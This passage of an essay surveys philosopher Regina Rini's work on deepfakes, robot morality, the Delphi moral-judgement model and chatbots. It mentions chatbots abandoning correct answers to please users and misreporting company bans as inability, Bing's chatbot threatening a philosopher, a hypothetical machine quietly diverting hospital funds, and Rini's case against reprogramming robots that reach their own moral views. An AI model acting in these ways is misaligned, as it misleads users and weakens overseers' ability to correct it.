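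The best early evidence for her view comes from Gabon. In late 2018 its president, Ali Bongo, who had not been seen in public since a stroke, appeared in a video that some opponents called a deepfake. It was probably genuine, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. This closely matches Rini's prediction, since the mere possibility of a deepfake caused the harm.

The signs were weaker in the United States. Rini told Boag that she knew of no prominent deepfake that had influenced anyone's vote in the 2020 presidential election, but she had begun to see people on Twitter respond to real videos by asking whether they were deepfakes. A handful of comments can't establish that trust in recordings has fallen, and some of the people asking may just have been prudent. By then Rini was more afraid of language models such as GPT-3, which could bury truthful news under machine-written text.

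In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) challenges both Rini and Fallis, arguing that deepfakes are not especially well suited to producing believable political misinformation. He says they can do harm, but that their power to do major harm in liberal party politics with sophisticated mass media is "highly conditional". Gabon, which one family had ruled for half a century, was hardly the kind of country he means, so it isn't a counterexample. Rini's prediction also depends on conditions, including a run of public disputes that nobody can settle quickly. In 2020 she was looking five or ten years ahead, so that period isn't over.

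### What a fake does to its target

A deepfake can harm the person it depicts even if it fools nobody. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), Rini and Cohen begin with pornography, which made up 96% of the deepfakes that the security firm Deeptrace found online in 2019. These videos typically put one woman's face on another woman's body, and neither has consented.

Feminists have long disagreed about pornography. Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon argued that it presents women as objects for men's use, while others reply that performers and female directors can use it to express women's sexuality without shame. Rini and Cohen argue that this defence does not apply to deepfakes, because it relies on the women's own choices. The composite figure in a deepfake has no will of her own and does whatever the video's creator wants. Reddit users casually requested videos of particular actresses in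 particular acts. Rini and Cohen call this virtual domination.

Their claim that nobody consents to deepfake pornography is too sweeping, since a performer could agree to let someone use her face. But it is true of the videos they discuss, which are bad enough to support their argument. They are less clear about a video that its maker never shows to anyone. They quote Dworkin's view that objectification happens "through social means", which fits a forum where men trade videos better than a file on one man's computer.

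The next harm affects people as speakers. According to a political legend, which Rini and Cohen think is almost certainly false, Lyndon Johnson once told an aide to spread a rumour that his opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson said he knew that, but wanted to make the man deny it. A deepfake of the act could have the same effect. Even if most viewers realised that it was probably fake, comedians might joke about it and reporters might keep asking until the politician had to call a press conference. Rini and Cohen argue that he would be harmed even if everyone believed his denial, because someone would have illegitimately forced him to speak. They call this illocutionary harm, after the philosophical term for what a person does in saying something, such as promising or denying.

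Rini and Cohen build on Rachel McKinney's work on "extracted speech", which includes confessions that police pressure out of innocent people. The comparison is a little strained, because a politician can refuse to hold a press conference, while an exhausted suspect may not be able to refuse an interrogator. Their better example is the actress Portia de Rossi. In 2001 a tabloid published real photographs of her with her girlfriend. De Rossi was not publicly out and didn't feel ready to talk about being a lesbian, but she was determined never to deny it. She stayed silent for several years, and respectable publications left the subject alone. If someone had made a deepfake in which she announced that she was a lesbian, the press would have reported it unless she denied it, so staying silent would have amounted to confirming it.

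The most speculative harm is to memory. In one experiment, people chose their favourite brands and later saw doctored photographs of themselves with different ones. Many accepted the brands in the photographs as their favourites. In another, researchers showed people doctored footage that seemed to show them cheating at gambling. The participants were willing to confess in writing, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen imagine what they call panoptic gaslighting, in which someone slightly alters one video after another of a victim's parties and dinners until she no longer trusts her memory at all.

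They think the damage would go beyond false beliefs. Following Bernard Williams, they hold that people turn their passing moods and impulses into settled beliefs partly by answering to one another in good faith. Rini had already argued that people can act for reasons only with one another's cooperation. A victim of panoptic gaslighting depends on others in the same way, but one of them uses that dependence against her.

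The experiments show that a fake can change what people believe about a single act, often a trivial one, but not that a series of fakes can destroy someone's confidence in her memory. The gaslighting scenario is also in some tension with the backstop paper, which warns that people will stop believing recordings, whereas the victim of gaslighting believes them over her own memory. Widespread suspicion of video would give her some protection. Rini and Cohen reply that knowing a video might be fake doesn't tell you that it is, especially if it shows you saying something you have sometimes thought. Ordinary people may also have more trouble than celebrities in finding out whether a video is fake. A politician's supporters will go through a suspicious clip frame by frame, but a woman whose friend shows her a doctored video from last year's party may know nobody who could check it.

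## Robots, moral judgement by machine, and chatbots

Rini was involved with artificial intelligence several years before she heard of deepfakes. According to her CV, she sat on committees at Oxford to hire postdoctoral researchers in AI safety (2012) and the social implications of AI (2013). At York she helped design an AI ethics curriculum for the business and engineering schools' successful bid for funding from the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. She taught a lecture course on the philosophy of AI in 2019 and served on committees to hire a postdoctoral researcher and a faculty member in AI ethics.

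Committee work is weak evidence of a member's own views, and Rini's writing on AI draws more on her work in moral psychology. She had argued that people treat one another as agents by asking for reasons and paying little attention to causes. In much of her writing on AI, she asks how far that practice can include machines.

### Robots as teenagers

Rini's essay *Raising good robots*, which was runner-up for the 2016 Sanders prize, appeared in the online magazine *Aeon* in April 2017. In it, Rini asks whether people should try to give intelligent machines a human morality.

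She begins with AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it played a move so strange that some expert commentators thought it was a mistake. Everyone could tell the move worked because Go has clear rules for who wins, but morality has no such rules. Rini imagines machines that take as much care not to damage sofas as we take with babies, and whose explanation makes no sense to us. She asks whether they have discovered something or gone wrong.

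The answer depends partly on what morality is. On what Rini calls the Celestial view, which she attributes to Plato, Kant and Sidgwick, morality is objective and independent of human nature. On the Organic view, which she traces from Aristotle through Hume to Bernard Williams, morality arises from the nature of a particular kind of creature, so other kinds of creatures might have a different morality.

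A Celestial should want machines to be better than we are. Rini illustrates this with a scenario set in 2026. A driverless car is taking your two children to school when three other children appear on a slippery road. The car can avoid them only by swerving into a flooded ditch, where your two will almost certainly drown. A Celestial who wants the best outcome for everyone will say the car should swerve and that your objection is a product of evolution.

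Rini doesn't try to refute this, but she objects that we could never tell whether such a machine was improving. We would need the machine only because we don't already know the moral truth, so one that had surpassed us would look much like one that had broken down, and we would almost certainly switch off either. This seems too pessimistic about argument. People have come to accept moral views that once struck them as outrageous, often because they were persuaded by argument, and a machine that could explain itself might persuade us gradually. Rini's own proposal relies on something like this.

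The Organic view suggests giving machines a nature as close to ours as possible, which a few simple rules can't achieve. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being, but Rini asks what a robot surgeon should do for a feverish pianist who has gangrene in her hand and would rather die than lose it. She wanted her medical ethics students to be able to explain their moral reasons even to people who disagreed. A robot surgeon would have to do the same, so we would need to train it to think as we do.

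A machine that can reflect this well may eventually ask why it has our values. Rini calls the first one to do so the First Robot Existentialist. It reads Aristotle or Darwin, notices that its nature differs from ours, and demands a justification. The truthful answer is that we gave it our values because this was safe and useful for us. Rini compares its position to that of people who discover that a supposedly universal truth was a tool for exploiting them. She thinks the robot would suffer, and that causing this suffering for cheap labour would be unworthy of us.

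The robot's complaint looks like a debunking argument, and Rini herself argued in 2016 that such arguments don't succeed by themselves. To reject its morality because of its origins, the robot must judge that exploitation is wrong, and it got that judgement from us too. Rini could reply that the robot objects to how we treated it, whether or not its beliefs are true. A woman who learns that her parents taught her honesty only to make her useful may resent them and still stay honest. On that reading, the story would be a good argument against creating such machines for our convenience, but a weaker argument that human morality would be wrong for them.

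Whether the robot would suffer is even less certain. Rini reasons that a useful machine would have to understand human concepts such as resentment and oppression. But someone can understand resentment without feeling it, as when they calmly explain why two colleagues aren't speaking.

Rini proposes instead that we treat thinking machines as we treat adolescents. They will start with many of our norms, because we won't allow anything else, and then reflect on them. We should let them reach moral conclusions that none of us accept, provided they can give intelligible reasons. A reason is intelligible if we can see why it might move someone, even if it doesn't persuade us. We may argue with the machines and try to instruct them, but we should not reprogram them to change their minds. Rini makes an exception for actions that pose a risk of "obvious, immediate harm", where she thinks we should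 intervene.

The driverless car has an intelligible reason for drowning your two children, which is that it saves three others. Rini's condition therefore lets it keep its opinion, and only the exception for immediate harm could stop it from acting. But children die whichever way it steers, so a rule against immediate harm doesn't settle what it should do. Slow harms raise a different problem. A machine that gradually moved a hospital's money away from patients it considered less important might never do anything obvious or immediate, and Rini would have us argue with it while it carried on. Parents can be that patient with a teenager partly because one teenager rarely has that much power.

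### Delphi and the crowd

In *Raising good robots*, Rini warns against making reflective machines copy human morality. She later joined a project on Delphi, a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language) that was trained to predict human moral judgements but could not reflect on them. Ten other researchers described Delphi in a 2021 preprint, and *Wired* interviewed Rini about it that year. She is a co-author of the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues. According to its statement of contributions, she provided expertise in moral philosophy and ethical theory, gave close guidance on applying it in the study, and helped write the paper.

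The team trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements of everyday situations. Most of the judgements came from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. Given a short description, Delphi returns a short verdict. It labels helping a friend good, but helping a friend spread fake news bad. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

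Jiang and colleagues connect this method to a 1951 proposal by the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested collecting different people's judgements about many cases and looking for the patterns behind them. Rawls never tried it, and the team presents Delphi as a way of doing it on a large scale. They argue for starting from examples instead of principles because general rules conflict in practice, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and because examples leave less room for the researchers' own values.

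On items it had not been trained on, Delphi agreed with the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, against 79.5% for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The comparison is now dated, and it favoured Delphi, which had learned from a huge number of judgements in the same collection, while GPT-4 was given no examples. The older GPT-3 improved from 60.2% to 82.8% when the researchers included examples in its instructions, so GPT-4 would probably have improved too. The test measures agreement with a particular group of people.

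Delphi learned that group's prejudices along with its judgements. The team combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm the right in 1.3% of all cases and about 6% of those involving wealth and class. The error rate fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should have* the right, so Delphi may partly have been describing the world as it is. It also judged eating with the left hand in India to be normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

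Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better data would not fix the basic problem. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight can be close to the truth, and someone can check it by weighing the ox. There is no similar way to check the average moral opinion. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce the prejudice.

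The 2021 preprint had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it described what people think and did not tell them what to do. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral verdict on a new case is a prescription, whatever the data behind it. They are right about the form of Delphi's answers, because Delphi outputs "It's wrong", whereas a pollster would report that most people think it's wrong. Calling the output a prediction helps readers of the journal article more than it helps people who type in a question and see only the verdict.

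Talat and colleagues also object that nobody is accountable for Delphi's verdicts. The crowdworkers judged other cases, and no particular person holds the opinion that Delphi produces. Rini had made a similar complaint about shared posts on social media. Finally, they argue that societies work out their ethics through debate, and that a machine that issues answers cuts the debate short. This is close to Rini's view of morality as an exchange of reasons, which makes her part in Delphi a little surprising.

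Jiang and colleagues concede much of the first objection in their 2025 paper. Rawls later held that ethics must use principles to correct common judgements as well as judgements to correct principles. They tried two ways of adding correction by principles, which Delphi lacked. In one, they collected new judgements on questions that members of the public had put to Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other social identities, and trained it further on those judgements. This cut the 1.3% error rate to 0.7%.

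The other addition is a system they call Delphi-Hybrid, which handles a case such as committing genocide for the greater good roughly as follows:

1. It rewords the case, splits it into parts, and asks Delphi to judge each version and part.
2. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules adapted from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill".
3. It marks the verdicts that contradict one another, then looks for the largest set it can keep with the fewest contradictions. Delphi's verdicts on the whole case count for more than the others.
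4. It takes a majority vote among the verdicts that remain.

Plain Delphi's answer about the genocide had been neutral, while the hybrid's answer condemned it. On difficult, morally charged questions from the public, the hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi, though it was 2% less accurate on the original collection.

This is a real improvement, and people can inspect the steps behind a verdict, which brings the system nearer to giving the intelligible reasons that Rini asked of robots. But it weakens the team's second argument for starting from examples, because somebody now has to choose the principles. Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's to demonstrate the method, without endorsing them. That is fair for an experiment, but anyone who put such a system to work would have to defend the choice and would again face the question of who is accountable. Jiang and colleagues say Delphi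 isn't ready to guide people's everyday decisions, and leave it to public debate whether a successor ever should.

### From parrots to people

Rini thought language models understood little. In July 2020 she contributed to the online symposium *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, where she called the model an "all-electronic statistical parrot". Emily Bender and her co-authors popularized the phrase "stochastic parrots" some months later. In the same symposium as Rini, David Chalmers was open to the idea that GPT-3 was conscious.

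In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Google fired him and many people mocked him online. Rini thought he was wrong about LaMDA, but argued in *The Guardian* that July that the mockery was misplaced, since she expects machines to become sentient one day. *AI Sentience and Moral Risk* (Crummett 2022) had already cited another of her arguments, that we may be strongly biased against noticing when machines become sentient, because recognising their rights will be expensive if we have built a society around using them.

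Rini's longest treatment of chatbots is *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, a draft she posted in August 2023. It appears to have no published version. Rini assumes that self-aware AI will not arrive in the next 50 to 100 years, though it may come soon afterwards, and asks how people should treat chatbots in the meantime. She gives no argument for these dates, but the danger she describes is to the people who use chatbots and doesn't depend on when machines acquire minds.

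The argument begins with the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched boys playing marbles in the early twentieth century. Younger boys treated the rules as orders from outside and often forgot them or made up new ones. Older boys, who helped make the rules, followed them much more reliably. Piaget concluded that people learn to govern themselves through reciprocity, in which each side can make demands and has to justify them, whereas authority works in only one direction.

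Rini takes from Piaget the idea that authority harms the person in charge, and not only the person who has to obey, whom it can stunt. If you never have to explain your orders, you can act on any whim, and you get out of the habit of asking whether you have a good reason. In Kant's terms, you lose autonomy because your impulses govern you. Parents of young children are in this position, since they can't negotiate everything with a two-year-old. Good parents escape it by gradually letting the child argue back.

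Chatbots put their users in the same position, and they never grow up. Rini points out that chatbots can follow a line of reasoning, so giving them instructions feels like giving orders to a person. But chatbots rarely insist on an opinion, and companies design them to please customers. Even when Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a *New York Times* journalist in 2023, and later threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar, users had first coaxed it into playing a darker self.

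Her remedy is to treat chatbots, at least some of the time, as if they were autonomous, by asking what they think, inviting them to disagree and taking their arguments seriously. She adapts this from Kant's notorious view that cruelty to dogs is wrong because it makes people callous towards one another. Rini rejects what Kant says about dogs but uses the same form of argument to protect the user's self-government. Her reason would hold even if chatbots certainly had no moral status. Anthropic, by contrast, was highly uncertain whether its models had moral status when it announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty to them, as *Business Standard* reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (October 2026).

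Rini uses a thought experiment to suggest that people can keep up this pretence with a machine they believe to be mindless. She imagines a program that studies everyone's social media accounts and predicts, before an election, what each person will post about the result. If it were accurate, she expects that people would panic about being mere machines themselves, but would go on making decisions and holding one another responsible. We already treat ourselves as autonomous while knowing that our behaviour has causes, and she thinks that treating chatbots the same way is a small further step. She draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought people could regain some control over the social forces that shape them by understanding those forces and deciding together what to use them for.

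The evidence for the danger is thin. Piaget observed children learning rules, and he extended the lesson to adults who give orders by philosophical inference. If the inference is right, people who spend their careers giving unexplained orders should be noticeably worse at governing themselves. They may be, but Rini offers no data on them or on heavy chatbot users.

Another difficulty is that a user who tells a chatbot to disagree is still giving the orders, as Rini herself says of the users who provoked Bing. Her best reply would be that the user benefits from having to answer the objection, just as a chess player can learn from a computer she can switch off at any time. This works only if the user takes the objection seriously, which is the habit Rini fears people will lose.

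Her own examples suggest that a chatbot may give an intelligible reason that does not explain its behaviour. She describes chatbots that present overwhelming evidence for an answer, then apologise and abandon it because the user says it is wrong. Others claim to be unable to do something when in fact the company has forbidden it. This is a serious problem for the condition she proposed for robots in 2017. A parent who asks a teenager for reasons wants to know what moved him, but a machine that is good at producing acceptable reasons could meet the condition without revealing what determined its behaviour.

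Rini considers a related worry, that companies and governments will use chatbots to manipulate people. Taking a chatbot's arguments seriously might seem to make this easier. She replies that we already treat salespeople as people who can reason, but stay on our guard because they are paid to persuade us. We can do the same with a chatbot, she argues, by demanding reasons and challenging the ones it gives. She expects bad motives to come out in the argument, though she admits that this is a Kantian article of faith.

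Questioning is a good defence against bad reasons, but a manipulator can also use good ones. A chatbot that recommends a mattress its owner sells may answer every question about it truthfully and never mention a better one from another shop. The customer would need to know about the better mattress to ask about it. She might learn of it from a friend, or from a second chatbot with a different owner.
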